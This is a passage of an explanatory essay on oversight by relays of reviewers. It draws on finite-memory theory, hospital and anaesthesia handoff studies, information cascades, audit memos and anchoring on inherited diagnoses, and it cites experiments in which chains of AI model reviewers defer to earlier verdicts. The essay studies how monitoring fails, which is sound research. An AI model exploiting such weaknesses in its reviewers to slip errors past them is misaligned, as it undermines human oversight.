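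The blocks slowly get longer. With a suitable schedule, the thousandth block of each kind contains ten tosses. If the coin favours heads, the chance of ten heads in a row is about 0.6% and the chance of ten tails is 0.01%, so a run of heads is 58 times as likely. By the millionth block, which has twenty tosses, a run of heads is more than 3,000 times as likely. Misleading runs eventually stop while correct ones keep coming, so the guess eventually stays correct. Jack Koplowitz later reduced the number of notes to three.

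If each reviewer sees only the last note, and a note can take only two values, the probability of reaching the right conclusion does not approach one as the chain of reviewers grows. *On Learning with Finite Memory* (Drakopoulos, Ozdaglar and Tsitsiklis, 2012) proves this for any evidence that is never close to conclusive, even if every reviewer has a different rule. It also shows that two values are enough if each reviewer sees the last two notes.

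In these schemes, each reviewer must know her place in the line. For a million reviewers that takes about 20 bits, more than the note itself, but whoever runs the relay can number the notes. A more serious drawback is that the schemes waste evidence, since almost every block ends without changing the guess. Reviewers must also follow the plan even when they could write a better verdict. Drakopoulos and colleagues report that the relay fails to reach the truth if each reviewer maximises her own chance of being right. This problem is related to what economists call information cascades, in which people copy earlier verdicts and ignore their own evidence.

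### Five possible notes and a detailed plan

Suppose a verdict depends on yes-or-no facts joined by "and", "or" and "not", with each "and" or "or" joining two parts. Barrington (1986), in *Bounded Width Branching Programs*, proved that a relay of reviewers can work out the verdict with only five possible notes, contrary to what other researchers had conjectured. At each step a reviewer looks up one fact specified in advance and changes the note according to a fixed instruction. The relay needs at most $4^d$ steps, where the depth $d$ is the largest number of "and" and "or" joins between any fact and the verdict (*Position-Based Quantum Cryptography and the Garden-Hose Game*, 2012).

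In the payment program, for example, a customer may pay twice if the timetable includes a retry after more than 24 hours (fact A) and the bank keeps reference numbers for only 24 hours (fact B). The note is a digit from 1 to 5, and there are two instructions for replacing it.

| Digit received | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction P | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Instruction Q | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

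The relay starts with the digit 1 and has four steps:

1. Look up A. If it is true, apply P.
2. Look up B. If it is true, apply Q.
3. Look up A again. If it is true, reverse P.
4. Look up B again. If it is true, reverse Q.

If both facts are true, the digit goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, then to 5 and finally to 3. If only one is true, its instruction and the reversal cancel out, and the digit ends at 1. It also ends at 1 if neither is true. A final 3 therefore means the timetable is dangerous.

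This method is needlessly elaborate for two facts, since the first reviewer could just write "A is true". Its advantage is that A can itself be a complicated claim, which a line of reviewers works out using the same five digits. When such a claim is true, its line moves the digits around a cycle through all five, and the planner can choose which cycle. Each further nested "and" makes the line at most four times as long, which gives $4^d$. "Not" adds no steps, and the planner can rewrite "A or B" using "and" and "not".

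This construction breaks down with four or fewer digits, because the moves in a deeply nested formula then always cancel. *Quantum and Stochastic Branching Programs of Bounded Width* states that with only two possible notes, even deciding whether most of the facts are true takes a number of steps that grows faster than any power of the number of facts.

A formula of depth 10 can cover 1,024 facts, and Barrington's method may then produce a plan with 1,048,576 steps. *Subquadratic Simulations of Balanced Formulae by Branching Programs* (Cai and Lipton, 1994) gives a shorter method for balanced formulas, which would reduce this to roughly 280,000. Someone who could remember everything would need to look up each fact only once, but reviewers who rely on short notes cannot always avoid repeated lookups. *The composition complexity of majority* (2022) derives a known limit for deciding whether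 most of $n$ facts are true. For any fixed number of possible notes, the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to $n\log n$, so reviewers have to return to the same facts more and more often as the record grows.

The method is also fragile, because P and Q never turn two different digits into the same one, so a single wrong digit anywhere makes the final digit wrong. If each reviewer slips once in a thousand steps, the chance that nobody slips in a plan of 1,024 steps is about 36%. A supervisor reading the notes would be unlikely to find the slip, because a 3 halfway through means nothing by itself. Barrington's relay therefore lacks one of the main attractions of short steps, which is that people can inspect what passes between them.

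### Known questions and second looks

Barrington's relay has two advantages over INDEX. The planner knows the exact question, while Alice in INDEX doesn't, and the reviewers can look at every fact as often as they need, while Bob can't go back to the record. A puzzle in Roughgarden's notes helps show how much each advantage matters.

Suppose an agent's log lists a million payments, and one account received more than half of them. Reviewers working in relay can find that account by reading the log once, passing on a note that contains only an account number and a counter. If the next payment went to the account in the note, the reviewer adds one to the counter. If it went to a different account, she subtracts one. When the counter is at zero, the account that received the next payment replaces the one in the note, and the count restarts at one. The other payments are too few to cancel all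 of those to the majority account, so that account must be the one in the note at the end. With a million possible accounts, the note takes about 40 bits.

But the relay may also end with an account number when no account received more than half of the payments. Roughgarden points out that no method with a small memory can check in one pass whether a majority exists. A second pass makes the check easy, because reviewers only need to count the payments to the account they found. So a reviewer who has to judge the answer may need to go back to the record, even though the people who produced the answer did not.

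A short note may not be enough even when its writer knows the question. Berg and colleagues describe a theorem by Ran Raz about learning a hidden list of $d$ yes-or-no values. Each piece of evidence names a random selection of positions in the list and reveals whether the number of yeses among them is odd or even. Someone with the whole record can work out the list from about $d$ pieces of evidence. With less than $d^2/25$ bits of memory, learning takes at least $2^{d/25}$ pieces, even if the rule for updating the memory changes from step to step. For a list of 1,000 values, the answer fits into 1,000 bits, but a relay whose notes hold fewer than 40,000 bits would need at least a trillion pieces of evidence. Half-finished reasoning can therefore take up far more room than its conclusion. The theorem is about doing a task, but a reviewer who must piece together a pattern from scattered clues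 could face the same difficulty.

Unlike the notes in all these models, real notes are written in ordinary words. The successful schemes assume that writer and reader agreed beforehand on exactly what every possible note means, while real writers and readers often misunderstand each other. The lower limits still hold for notes in English, since English is just another code, but there is no reason to expect real notes to come close to them.

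Real notes also hold far more than three or four bits. Half a page of text has room for thousands, enough to make Hellman and Cover's minimum negligible in the coin example. If a note of that length leads to a wrong verdict on one simple question that everyone knew in advance, the reason is probably not lack of space but that the writer chose badly what to include or the reader misunderstood. Lack of space is a more plausible reason when the record is very long and the next question could concern any part of it.

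The good results also depend on a planner. Cover's schedule needs one who knows which two hypotheses the relay is testing. Barrington's needs one who has written down the exact formula for the verdict, and nobody at the shop had a formula for deciding whether a payment program is safe.

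## How much is left out of hospital handoffs, and whether it harms patients

Doctors hand over their patients at the end of every shift, usually with a short note, a conversation or both. The best measurements of what a handoff loses come from hospitals, where researchers can compare what a doctor passes on with what experts think essential, list the questions that come up during the night, ask both doctors what they understood, and count deaths and complications afterwards. There are also many handoffs to study. *Nighttime clinical encounters* (2015), a study of trainee doctors in San Antonio, Texas, cites one estimate that handoffs per patient rose by 11% after the United States limited trainees' hours in 2003, and another that handoffs per first-year trainee rose by 40%.

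These studies measure three things that are easy to confuse. *Retention* is the share of a fixed list of facts that survives the handoff. *Coverage* is the share of the essential facts, as judged by experts, that the outgoing doctor includes. *Sufficiency* is the share of later questions that the incoming doctor can answer from the note alone. High retention doesn't guarantee high coverage or sufficiency. In the payment case, Tom passed on Ines's note unchanged, so retention was perfect, but Ruth still didn't know about the 24-hour limit.

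Nearly all the hospital evidence is about handing over ongoing work. The night doctor takes over the patient's care and doesn't have to decide whether the day doctor did a good job. But she does have to make other judgements, such as whether a new fever is dangerous, and these depend on context much as a reviewer's verdict does.

### Passing on a fixed list of facts

In 2007, Bhabra and colleagues tested how well doctors passed on information about 12 invented patients, each described by 20 facts, through five consecutive handovers. When the doctors only talked, 2.5% of the facts remained at the end. When they also took notes, 85.5% remained, and with a printed sheet that listed every fact, 99% did. The doctors lost important facts about as often as minor ones.

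If each handover lost the same proportion, doctors who relied on speech kept a little under half of what they heard each time, and doctors who took notes kept about 97%. The large benefit of taking notes is encouraging for relays in which everything passes in writing.

But someone had put all 20 facts on the sheet before the first handover, so the 99% shows only that the doctors avoided losing them. Composing a note, as Ines did, also means choosing what to include. The note-takers in the experiment were closer to taking dictation. Even so, one of their results is discouraging. Important facts survived no more often than minor ones, which suggests the note-takers weren't protecting what mattered most.

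### Leaving out what experts consider essential

Huber, Moyano and Blondon (2024), in *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, measured how much essential information doctors passed on in a simulated night shift at the University Hospitals of Geneva. Each of the thirty doctors took over four patients at the start of the shift, dealt with telephone calls from a nurse, and then had to leave early and hand six patients to a colleague. On average, they passed on 51.9% of the content that three senior doctors had agreed was essential, with individual scores ranging from 16% to 68%. Half of the participants were supervisors, who had on average six and a half years' more experience than the residents (doctors still in specialist training) but did no better.

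These handoffs were spoken, so written notes might have kept more. The doctors left out about half of what the experts wanted, and only 37.2% of what they did pass on was on the experts' list. In 54% of the handoffs they gave no warning about what might go wrong overnight. Longer handoffs tended to be more complete, but lack of time doesn't seem to have been the main difficulty. The average handoff took 12 minutes for all six patients, and a doctor who left out what the experts thought unnecessary could have covered a good deal more in that time.

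A different panel of experts might have listed different facts. Huber and colleagues cite research in which individual experts' answers differed from a group's consensus by 59%. Some of the apparent omissions may therefore be reasonable disagreements about what matters. That is only partly reassuring, because the writer and the reader of a note can disagree in the same way.

### Questions that come up during the night

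Researchers can measure whether a note is sufficient without a panel of experts, by checking it against the questions that come up overnight. Fogerty, Schoenfeld and colleagues (2013), in *Effectiveness of written hospitalist sign-outs in answering overnight inquiries*, studied a service at Yale–New Haven Hospital where handoffs were unusual in being almost entirely written, because the day team had generally left before the night team arrived and the two rarely spoke. The note, or sign-out, had a free-text summary and a list of things to do. On six days in 2012, fifteen fully trained night doctors filled in a card for each question they received about a patient, most of which came from nurses.

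The doctors recorded 124 questions. They consulted the note for 89 of them and found it sufficient on its own for 27 of those (30%). The note was most often sufficient for checking routine orders, where it answered five of seven questions. For questions about medication, a change in the patient's condition or the plan of care, it was sufficient 24% to 29% of the time. When the note was not enough, doctors most often turned to other physicians' notes in the chart.

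The day team's notes contained most of what the researchers looked for. Each note got one point for the diagnosis or symptoms, one for the history of the hospital stay, one for the patient's current condition and one for an update within the past day. Half of the notes scored all four points and nearly all the others scored three, but the score didn't reliably predict whether a note would be sufficient to answer a question. Notes were sufficient for 40% of questions about patients admitted within the past two days, but only 16% of questions about patients who had been in hospital longer. One plausible reason is that the chart keeps growing while the note stays short, although the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for other factors.

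The night doctors also recorded whether the day team had predicted each event. Of the 119 events with an answer, the team had predicted 17 and missed 102 (86%). The night doctors thought the team could have predicted 47 of those 102. By that judgment, the day team predicted 17 of 64 predictable events, or about a quarter. The true share may be somewhat higher, because events look more predictable to someone who already knows they happened.

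So the notes could have been much better. About 72% of them included neither advice about what to expect nor tasks for the night. But the night doctors judged that nobody could have predicted the other 55 events, nearly half of the total. For those events, the day team was in the same position as Alice in the INDEX problem, who must write her message without knowing which fact Bob will need.

Doctors elsewhere relied on the note much less. In *Answering questions on call* (McSweeney, Landrigan and colleagues, 2013), a physician followed 15 first-year trainees at Boston Children's Hospital on 28 nights. The trainees reported using the written note for 7.3% of the 233 questions they answered and the spoken handoff for another 25.3%. The observer saw them look at the note for 21%, so it may have jogged their memories without their reporting it. In *Assessment of internal medicine trainee sign-out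 quality and utilization habits* (Fogerty, Rizzo and Horwitz, 2013), 21 first-year trainees at two hospitals reported using the spoken or written handoff for 56% of questions.

| Setting | Type of handoff | Questions | How often the doctor used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale, fully trained doctors | Written only | 124 | 74% |
| Boston, first-year trainees | Written and spoken | 233 answered | Note 7.3% by their own report, 21% by observation; speech 25.3% |
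| San Antonio, first-year trainees | Written and spoken | 289 | Note 27.7% |
| Two hospitals, first-year trainees | Written or spoken | 167 | 56% for either |

The Boston notes may have been adequate for more than 7.3% of questions, because the trainees said they already knew the answer to more than half and so had no reason to look it up. They had also spoken to the day team, and most had already worked at least one night that week. They used the written note less as the week went on. A fresh reviewer also has general knowledge but doesn't remember the patients from the night before.

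In San Antonio, doctors relied on the note alone for 10 of 289 calls and consulted the nurse, the chart or both for 94.4%. A gap in the note therefore probably delayed these doctors by a few minutes rather than leaving them without an answer. The Yale figures are fairly grim for decomposed oversight, because a doctor with only the note would have lacked an adequate answer to 62 of the 89 questions for which she consulted it.

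Handoffs didn't obviously improve with experience. Fogerty, Rizzo and Horwitz compared trainees in their first weeks with trainees near the end of the same year. Day teams had anticipated 47% of the questions overall, but the proportion fell as the year went on. Haste may explain some of this. It may also be that people who write notes seldom find out what their readers needed. The San Antonio trainees wrote something in the chart about only 6 of 158 calls that required a clinical decision, though they did talk to the day teams in the morning.

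### Senders who think they were understood

Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010), in *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, asked outgoing paediatric trainees at the University of Chicago to predict what their replacements would name as the most important information about each of 72 patients, then asked the replacements. The senders failed to convey the most important piece of information 60% of the time, even though they believed they had. The two trainees also disagreed about the reasons behind 60% of the items, yet both rated the handoffs highly.

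Conditions were better than in many hospitals. According to UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010), the trainees talked in a room set aside for handoffs, with more experienced physicians supervising. They could also look at their written notes during the interviews, which makes the 60% harder to interpret, since a fact that the replacement didn't mention might still have been on the page in front of her. The researchers measured whether two people agreed on what had been important, not whether facts were left out. But a busy reader can easily pass over a fact she thinks is minor, which could do as much damage as leaving it out.

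Clark and Brennan's account of conversation suggests that the senders may have been so confident because a polite nod can pass for understanding even when the listener has missed a great deal. All thirty of the Geneva doctors asked questions when they received their patients at the start of the simulation, but only one repeated back what he or she had understood, and for only one patient.

In Chicago, the replacement picked up 65% of tasks and 69% of advice about what to do if something happened, but only 38% of background facts. Ines might therefore have done better to write "block any retry after 24 hours" than to state how long the bank keeps its reference numbers. But she could write such an instruction only if she had foreseen the danger, and the day team at Yale foresaw only about a quarter of the predictable dangers.

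### Operations that change hands

Doctors leave out a lot, but that doesn't prove patients are harmed. Anaesthetists sometimes hand over in the middle of an operation, which gives researchers a direct way to check. Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?*, reviewed 14 studies of the practice. The largest covered 313,066 major operations in Ontario, Canada, between 2009 and 2015. In 5,941 of these, one anaesthetist handed over to another and did not return. Within 30 days, 44% of those patients had died, returned to hospital or suffered a major complication, compared with 29% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for the patients' health, the type and length of the operation and several other differences, the gap was about 7 percentage points, and the risk of death was 1.45 times as high with a handover.

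The HandiCAP trial in Germany randomly assigned patients to have a handover or not. It enrolled 1,817 patients with serious existing illness who were scheduled for major surgery lasting at least two hours. The combined rate of death, readmission and serious complications was 30% with a handover and 33% without, a difference that chance could easily produce. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval was an increase of about 2 percentage points with a handover, so the trial was large enough to detect harm on the scale of the Ontario estimate.

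One reason for the conflict is that handovers don't happen at random in ordinary practice. A long operation is more likely to outlast someone's shift, and also more likely to go badly even without a handover. The Ontario operations with a handover averaged five hours and twenty minutes, against three hours and twenty minutes for the rest, and were more often urgent.

In *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications*, O'Reilly-Shah, Melanson and colleagues (2019) found that the apparent effect of a handoff depended largely on what they adjusted for. Across 12,111 operations at two hospitals in Atlanta, the unadjusted odds of a complication or readmission were 58% higher when the supervising anaesthetist changed. They were still 51% higher after adjusting for the patient's age, sex and general health. After further adjustment for the operation's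 length and complexity, and whether it took place in the evening or at a weekend, the increase was 5%, well within the range of chance.

This doesn't fully explain the Ontario result, because that study also adjusted for the length of the operation. But it sorted operations into ten bands by length, and the longest band could still contain very different operations. It also did not adjust for the time of day. Differences of this kind between patients seem likely to explain a good part of the remaining gap, though nobody can say how much.

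The handovers in HandiCAP also differed from those in Ontario. Melanie Meersch-Dini, one of the HandiCAP investigators, described the trial in a talk summarised by Rethinking Clinical Trials, a website about research methods. The trial left out night and weekend surgery, when tired staff might make a handover riskier. The investigators told the anaesthetists what information to pass on, but not how. In the German system, a senior anaesthetist supervises three or four operating rooms, so someone else responsible for the patient was usually still available after the handover. In Ontario, one physician typically looked after one patient, and a complete handover replaced that physician.

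Handovers during heart surgery remain a worry. *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality* covers 102,156 heart operations. After adjustment, patients whose anaesthetist changed during the operation died at 1.89 times the rate of other patients over the next 30 days, although a broader set of serious events showed no clear increase. The study is observational and has the same weakness as the larger Ontario study, but the German trial of daytime surgery may not settle the question for every kind of operation.

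Pooling the studies hasn't resolved the disagreement. Zou and colleagues combined eight of them and concluded that a handover raises the risk of death or serious complications by 44%. Yet seven of the eight had found adjusted increases of 23% or less, or no increase, and the eighth, which had only 927 patients, found 44%. Any average of those results would be below 44%, so the review appears to have pooled unadjusted figures. HandiCAP was the only randomised trial among the 14 studies, so it deserves far more weight in judging whether handovers cause harm.

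HandiCAP measured the net effect of handovers, so some information may still have been lost at each one. The incoming anaesthetist can see the patient, the monitors and the chart, and can ask the surgeon. She may also be less tired than the person she replaces, and could notice something her colleague had stopped looking for. A reviewer with only a note lacks most of these ways to make up for what it left out.

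### Fatigue against familiarity

Vineet Arora, a researcher on the Chicago study, described choosing between a tired doctor who knows the patient and a rested one who may not as a tradeoff "between fatigue and familiarity." Hospitals have tested this tradeoff on a large scale by changing how long residents may work. Shorter shifts generally mean more handoffs, so if handoffs were very dangerous, limiting hours should harm patients unless the extra rest made up for it.

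Two large American trials found little difference in patient outcomes between standard duty-hour limits and more flexible rules. HealthDay's *Flexible duty hour policies don't harm patient outcomes* (2016) reports on FIRST, which randomly assigned 117 surgical training programmes to one or the other. Among 138,691 patients, outcomes were no worse under the flexible rules. iCOMPARE, a similar trial of 63 internal medicine programmes, found no meaningful difference in deaths.

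Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues (2020), in *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*, looked at errors instead. Some of them had run an earlier trial in which residents made 36% more serious errors on a schedule with shifts of 24 hours or more. They expected to confirm this in six children's intensive care units. Each unit spent eight months on a schedule with long shifts and eight months on one with shifts of 16 hours or less, while observers followed the residents around the clock. The residents slept more on the schedule with shorter shifts but made serious errors more often, at 97.1 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79.0 on the schedule with long shifts.

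The study's design gives little reason to blame the handoffs, because most patients changed hands every evening under both schedules. The workload did change, because the units had to spread the same residents over more shifts. Each resident looked after an average of 8.8 patients with the shorter shifts and 6.7 with the longer ones. The results also varied between hospitals. Errors rose in three units, fell in one and stayed about the same in two. The unit where they fell had started with the fewest patients per resident, and the three where they rose had started with the most.

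Adjusting for workload gave conflicting results. The shorter shifts cut errors almost by half in one version of the analysis and raised them by about a third in another, depending only on how the researchers entered the number of patients into the model.

Daitch, Poran and Leibovici (2025), in *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency*, reviewed 108 studies of such reforms, eight of them randomised. Here too, the observational studies and the trials had different results, but this time the change looked beneficial in the observational studies. Across all the studies of shifts limited to 16 hours or less, the odds of death within 30 days were 16% lower. In the randomised trials that measured deaths, the risk with shorter shifts was 1.02 times the usual level, which is close to no effect. Many of the other studies compared patients before and after a reform, sometimes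 many years apart, and medicine had improved in the meantime. When the reviewers left out studies that spanned more than five years, the apparent benefit outside surgery disappeared.

None of these trials changed only the number of handoffs. With shorter shifts, doctors were better rested but often knew their patients less well, and death counts cannot separate the two effects.

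## How mistakes and verdicts pass from one reviewer to the next

Most of the hospital studies count what a handoff leaves out, but a note can also mislead by what it includes. Suppose Ines had misread the bank's manual and written that the bank keeps each reference number for 24 days. Ruth would have approved the 48-hour retry with more confidence than if the note had not mentioned a limit. A cautious reader may notice a gap and ask about it, but a false statement gives her no reason to ask.

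Ines might also pass on a verdict she reached too early, or more certainty than her evidence supports. March and Simon called this uncertainty absorption. A verdict is harder to deal with than a plain error because it may well be right, and one purpose of a note is to save the next reviewer from starting again.

### Information cascades

Suppose reviewers decide, one after another, whether an agent's work is safe. Each examines her own piece of evidence, which points to the right answer 70% of the time. She also sees all the earlier verdicts, but none of the evidence behind them. She gives the verdict that is more likely to be right, and if both are equally likely, she follows her own evidence.

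1. The first reviewer has only her own evidence, so her verdict reveals what it was.
2. The second reviewer's evidence either agrees with the first verdict or cancels it out. She follows her own evidence in both cases, so her verdict reveals it too.
3. If the first two verdicts agree, the third reviewer goes along with them whatever her own evidence suggests, because two pieces outweigh one. Her verdict tells the fourth reviewer nothing new, so the fourth does the same, and so does everyone after her.
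4. If the first two verdicts disagree, they cancel out, and the third reviewer is in the position of the first.

The first two reviewers are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Otherwise the process starts again. The chance that the line settles on the wrong answer is therefore

$$\frac{0.09}{0.49 + 0.09} \approx 15.5\%$$

This is an *information cascade*, and it can happen even though every reviewer gives the best answer she can with what she knows. It usually starts quickly. The chance that none has started after ten reviewers is only about 1.3%. Once one starts, more reviewers make no difference, so an endless line does about as well as five reviewers who vote without seeing one another's verdicts. The majority of those five is wrong 16.3% of the time.

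In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) describe a version of the cascade model in which a reviewer tosses a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced. The second reviewer therefore sometimes copies the first against her own evidence, and the third can't tell when this has happened. If each reviewer's own evidence is right 70% of the time, their formula gives a 24.7% chance of a wrong cascade, in which later reviewers keep copying a wrong verdict.

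A slightly better first reviewer can make things worse still. If she is right 71% of the time and everyone knows it, every later reviewer defers to her even when his own evidence disagrees, and the whole line is wrong 29% of the time. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in order from most junior to most senior. Bikhchandani and colleagues report that US Navy courts still do something similar.

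| What reviewers pass on | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing (one reviewer alone) | 30% |
| Verdicts, with the first reviewer right 71% of the time | 29% |
| Verdicts, with a coin toss when information balances | 24.7% |
| Verdicts, with own evidence deciding when information balances | 15.5% |
| The evidence itself, after 21 reviewers | 2.6% |

Passing on the evidence removes the effect. Each reviewer adds one more piece, and the chance of error keeps falling towards zero as the line grows. A count is enough, such as "fourteen pieces for, seven against". An exact probability would also work here. If the first reviewer writes 70% and the second finds evidence that agrees, the second writes 84.5%. A third with contrary evidence brings the figure back to 70%. Readers can work out the balance of the evidence so far from that figure, but not from the word "safe".

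Cascades are also easy to break, because they rest on so little evidence. Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017), in *How fragile are information cascades?*, supposed that some reviewers ignore the earlier verdicts and follow only their own evidence. Nobody knows which reviewers these are, but they contradict a wrong cascade more often than a right one, so later reviewers can eventually tell the two apart. The best policy is to make such reviewers rarer as the line grows. If each reviewer's own evidence is right 70% of the time, the paper's formula implies that a reviewer about a thousand places down the line should ignore the earlier verdicts with a probability of roughly 2.4%, and her chance of error is then about 0.7%. An organiser could arrange this by hiding the earlier verdicts from a few reviewers chosen at random.

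The model is about judging, but it is simpler than most oversight. All its reviewers answer the same question, whereas Ines, Tom and Ruth each judged a different part of the work. It also assumes that reviewers' errors are independent. If the reviewers are copies of one AI model and share a blind spot, passing on all the evidence won't correct it. Still, cascades seem to happen in practice. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite evidence that kidney patients turn down good organs because patients ahead of them in the queue did so, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the organ.

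### AI reviewers who see earlier verdicts

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, had AI models judge invented credit applications in chains of four. The models played a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate, in all 24 orders, and the last reviewer in each chain made the decision. With large models, the four agreed more than 99.9% of the time, and later reviewers corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors. Small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of errors.

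At least some of the agreement among the four reviewers came from deference. Approval rates were lowest when the risk manager went first and highest when the data scientist did, but the order made no difference when the four voted independently. Some of the agreement might also have arisen without any influence, since all four were copies of one model reading the same application.

The chains also had roughly the opposite problem to uncertainty absorption. When an earlier reviewer wrote something like "slightly elevated but acceptable", the risk manager tended to read it as a warning, and refusals rose by 23% compared with neutral wording of the same data. An honest hedge can therefore also mislead a reader who doesn't know how much doubt the writer meant to express.

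A larger experiment contradicts Bajaj and colleagues' conclusion that more capable models make cascades worse. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on recommending newly written songs. Each agent saw 48 titles, chose four, read their lyrics and said which it would recommend. Some agents also saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song. Seeing those counts shifted every model's recommendations away from the ones it made independently, but more capable models shifted less. GPT-5 shifted about as much as people had in an earlier experiment of the same kind, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, shifted more than eight times as much as people had.

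The second study deserves more weight on this point because it covers many more models, and newer ones. Bajaj and colleagues compared two small models with two large ones, all now old. But songs have no right answer, and larger models may still defer more when an earlier reviewer gives a persuasive argument instead of a number.

Greater capability did not reliably lead groups to correct themselves, either. In 15 of the 16 human groups, later choices moved back towards the songs that people liked when they chose independently, but the AI groups showed no consistent movement in that direction. When Hashemi and colleagues let each agent read twelve songs instead of four, the herding weakened, which suggests that earlier verdicts do harm partly by determining what the next reviewer looks at.

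### Audit working papers

Auditing is closer to decomposed oversight than medicine is, because its purpose is to judge someone else's work. Less experienced auditors examine a company and record their findings in working papers, and a more senior auditor reviews the papers and decides.

Ricchiute (1998), in *Evidence, Memory, and Causal Order in a Complex Audit Decision Task*, studied how auditors decide whether to doubt that a company can stay in business. An audit senior, who ranks below a partner, made an initial decision and then documented the evidence, and a partner made the final decision from the senior's file. In two experiments, the senior's decision biased which evidence the senior later recognised, and the order in which the senior arranged the evidence affected the partner's decision. So a file can convey a verdict even if nobody writes it down. Ricchiute examined the same influence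 again in *The effect of audit seniors' decisions on working paper documentation* (1999).

The instructions for writing a memo can also skew it. Agoglia, Kida and Hanno (2003), in *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos*, gave auditors a case based on a real company that had suffered fraud and asked how well the company's controls would prevent fraud. Some auditors wrote down evidence that supported their conclusion, some wrote down the important evidence on both sides, and some wrote down the important evidence on both sides for each component of the controls separately. The auditors who went component by component judged the company safer than the others did, and the type of memo also affected the reviewers' judgements.

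In a follow-up, *The Effect of Fraud Assessment Documentation Structure*, Agoglia, Beaudoin and Tsakumis paired 54 auditors with 54 reviewers and asked both to rate four serious weaknesses from 1 (very likely to be a problem) to 10 (very unlikely).

| Type of memo | Items of evidence in memo | Favourable items | Writer's rating | Reviewer's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 21.0 | 7.9 | 3.89 | 4.04 |
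| Both sides | 27.9 | 14.6 | 3.94 | 3.92 |
| Both sides, by component | 51.9 | 33.4 | 5.61 | 4.60 |

The longest memos accompanied the worst judgements. Omission can't explain this, because these memos contained about 18 unfavourable items on average, compared with about 13 in each of the other types. But they also contained far more favourable items, since even a company with serious fraud does most things properly, and these seem to have diluted the unfavourable ones. A longer note from Ines could have had the same effect if she had surrounded the 24-hour limit with fifty reassuring facts.

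The reviewers corrected for most of the skew. Component memos raised the writers' ratings by about 1.7 points but the reviewers' by only about 0.6, which could be chance. The correction came mainly from reviewers with more experience of this kind of review, whose ratings averaged 3.79, against 5.03 for those with less. However, every reviewer also had the full case file, with its 126 items of evidence, so the experiment measures how well people resist a skewed memo when they can check it. A fresh reviewer with only the memo would probably do worse.

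### Doctors who inherit a diagnosis

The clearest evidence that an earlier verdict can cause a later mistake comes from a randomised trial in Basel, reported in *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* (Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues, 2021). Medical students and doctors examined a mannequin whose operator answered their questions as a patient having a heart attack. The patient said he had phoned his family doctor. In one version the doctor had called it an emergency, and in the other the doctor had suspected a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Everything else about the patient was the same.

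| Family doctor's opinion | Students who diagnosed a heart attack | Doctors who diagnosed a heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| An emergency | 92% | 95% |
| Heart attack (correct) | 94% | not tested |
| Pulmonary embolism (wrong) | 27% | 65% |

The correct suggestion barely helped, because nearly everyone could diagnose the patient without it. Hearing the wrong one made the students much less accurate. Participants who heard the wrong diagnosis had an extra minute to examine the patient but asked about as many questions as those who heard none. They rarely tested the suggestion, and knowing more about heart attacks didn't protect the students. The doctors' actions were better than their diagnoses, since 91% of those who heard the wrong diagnosis either made the right one anyway or ordered the heart tracing that would probably have revealed it. The estimate for doctors is less precise because the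 researchers stopped that part of the trial early, after 44 people.

Wrong suggestions did not reduce accuracy in a Rotterdam study, *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning* (Staal, Speelman and colleagues, 2022). Medical interns read six referral letters, which suggested a correct diagnosis, a wrong one or none. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average accuracy was 0.51 with a wrong suggestion and 0.46 without a suggestion. They considered fewer alternatives when the letter suggested a diagnosis, whether it was right or wrong. The main analysis included 39 interns, so the study could have missed a modest effect, but it is unlikely to have missed one as large as the effect on the Basel students.

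One likely reason for the difference is that the Rotterdam interns had all the relevant facts in front of them, while the Basel participants had to decide what to ask. An inherited verdict may do most of its harm by influencing what evidence the next reviewer looks for. Records from American veterans' hospitals fit this explanation. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, examined 108,019 emergency visits by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. Before a doctor saw each patient, a nurse wrote down the reason for the visit, and in 4.1% of cases the nurse mentioned heart failure. After adjustment for differences between the patients, doctors tested 8.8% of this group for a pulmonary embolism, compared with 13.4% of the others. When they did test, they took about 15 minutes longer. Yet embolisms were found within 30 days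 at about the same rate in both groups, 1.2% and 1.1%.

All of these patients had heart failure, so the nurse's note was true. It seems to have misled doctors by suggesting an explanation for the breathlessness. The study is observational, though, and patients who told the nurse their heart was to blame may have told the doctor the same. Ly and colleagues suggest giving doctors the symptoms instead of a diagnosis.

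In an experiment reported in *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, hospital residents who had just seen a series of correct suggestions accepted no more wrong ones than other residents did. Such an increase in trust would make mistakes even more likely to pass from one reviewer to the next. A reviewer who has relied on the same colleague or AI model for a year may still have become more trusting.

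### Retelling

A statement can also change as people pass it on. In *Remembering* (1932), the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people retell a story from memory, each working from the previous person's version. The stories became shorter and more conventional as unfamiliar details disappeared or turned into familiar ones. People tended to change the story in the same directions, so the errors added up instead of cancelling out.

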